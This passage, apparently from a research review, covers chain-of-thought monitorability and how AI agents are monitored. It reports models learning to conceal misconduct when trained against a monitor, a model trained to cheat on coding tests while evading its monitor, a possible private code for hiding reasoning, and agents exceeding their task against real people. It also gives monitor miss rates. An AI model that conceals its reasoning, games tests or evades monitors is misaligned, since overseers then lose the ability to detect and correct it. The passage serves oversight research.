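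*Astra is hard to monitor* adds that OpenAI uses the chain of thought as evidence that Astra is well aligned, although the same document reports that the chain of thought has become less informative. The absence of warning signs may therefore only mean that the model discloses less. This objection is sound, but it applies only when a verifier finds nothing. A written plan to cheat is still good evidence of an intention to cheat, even if the chain of thought is less informative overall, so a developer loses little by acting on it. It would be a mistake to let a risky action through because the reasoning contained no warning.

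Anyone relying on a verifier needs up-to-date measurements of each model to know how much weight to give the absence of a warning. The 2025 paper recommended that developers evaluate and report monitorability. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) describes how developers file this information with the EU's AI Office under the European Union's code of practice for AI developers.

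### Training for informative reasoning

Developers may be able to reverse some of the decline. Baker and colleagues showed that rewarding a model for reasoning that a monitor approves of can teach it to conceal misconduct. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) therefore leave the monitor out of training and reward reasoning that makes the model's own output easier to predict.

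The model produces a group of rollouts for each prompt. For each rollout, the training program computes

reward = [log P(output | prompt, its own reasoning) − log(average P(output | prompt, each reasoning in the group))] / output length

Suppose a group has two rollouts, one that plans to hard-code a test result and one that plans to solve the problem. If the model gives the hard-coded program a probability of 0.8 after the first plan and 0.2 after the second, the average is 0.5, and the first rollout's reward before dividing by length is log(0.8/0.5), or 0.47. If both chains of thought are so vague that the probability is 0.5 after each, the reward is zero.

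Training focuses on the least informative three quarters of the chains of thought. A second term penalises the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain. Without this penalty, the model could earn the reward by developing a private code in which innocuous-looking phrases stand for particular outputs.

Anwar and colleagues first tried this on GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that they had trained to write shorter reasoning. On hard science questions, that earlier training had lowered monitorability from 3.79 to 3.48 on a four-point scale, as judged by another language model. The new training recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

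A harder test used a 7-billion-parameter model that Anwar and colleagues had trained to cheat on programming tasks while evading a monitor that read its reasoning.

| Model | Answers that cheat | Answers that solve the task | Cheating that the monitor catches | False alarms on other answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the new training | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| With the reward only | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
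| With the reward and the penalty | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

With both the reward and the penalty, undetected cheating fell from about 85% of all answers to about 17%. Most of the drop came from the model cheating less often, since better detection alone would have reduced undetected cheating only to about 54%. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheats. With the reward alone, it caught a larger share, but about three quarters of its flags would have been false alarms, compared with just over a fifth when the penalty was included.

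In models whose reasoning had not been deliberately degraded, the training also helped monitors and probes predict unsafe behaviour on three benchmarks. But Anwar and colleagues acknowledge that no training objective can rule out a model learning to write informative reasoning most of the time and selectively conceal information.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) takes the opposite approach and uses a language model's verdicts as the reward. One copy of this judge, the monitor, reads the reasoning and predicts whether the model will do something specified, such as deliberately giving a wrong answer. Another copy checks the answer itself. The model earns 4 points if the monitor correctly predicts misbehaviour, loses 2 if the monitor is wrong in either direction, and gets nothing if the monitor correctly predicts good behaviour. Under this scoring alone, the model earns more by misbehaving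 openly than by behaving well, and *Learning to Be Monitored* warns that the reward doesn't guarantee that general accuracy is preserved. The reward also trains the model to satisfy a particular judge, which Anwar and colleagues' method avoids.

### Monitors on working agents

Developers already run monitors on agents while they work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal system, which has four automated layers:

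- probes on the model's activations
- a language model that reviews the agent's behaviour
- an agent that investigates further
- an automated investigation

People respond to what these layers find. *Rogue AI agents* reports that the probes inspect every token the model produces and pass on worrying signals for closer examination. The production monitor for Astra reads the inputs, the chain of thought, and the tool calls and their results.

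A signal from the probes therefore leads first to more checking rather than an immediate halt. OpenAI says the system is meant to let responders intervene before an incident escalates. In interwhen, by contrast, a failed check automatically blocks a forbidden tool call. The slower layers can prevent a harmful action only if the system makes the agent wait, or if the harm takes several actions to develop.

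Screening runs with inexpensive probes first keeps costs down. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent research, notes that running a monitor as capable as the model itself can double the cost of generating text. Because misconduct is rare, most of the runs the probes flag will be harmless, so it helps to have a reviewer check them. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 runs involve misconduct, and that the probes catch 9 of them but also flag 2% of the harmless runs. Halting at every flag would interrupt about 2,000 harmless runs. If a reviewer confirms 8 of the 9 real cases and wrongly upholds 1% of the false alarms, people receive only 28 alarms, 8 of them real. The second check adds delay and can miss real cases that the probes caught.

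AISI also added real-time monitoring to its own tests after agents in a cybersecurity evaluation exceeded their task by taking action against real people (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

Published error rates for such monitors depend heavily on how the test was built. Real examples of harmful agent behaviour are scarce, so developers usually measure misses on artificial ones. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the method used to generate them. Faisal (2026), in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks*, identifies the monitor as a retired one based on GPT-5.4 that read both actions and reasoning. The agent it monitored had 30 routine tasks in setting up computer infrastructure,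 each with a secret harmful side task. The monitor missed at most 0.5% of the successful attacks produced by ordinary prompting, so a developer who had tested only those would have badly overestimated how well it worked.

Whether a 23% miss rate is acceptable depends on what the monitor has to prevent. If an agent makes five harmful attempts and the monitor's misses are independent, it will miss all five less than 0.1% of the time. That would be enough to expose an agent that misbehaves repeatedly, but real misses probably share causes, so they would cluster. If the first attempt does irreversible damage, the monitor fails to prevent it nearly a quarter of the time.
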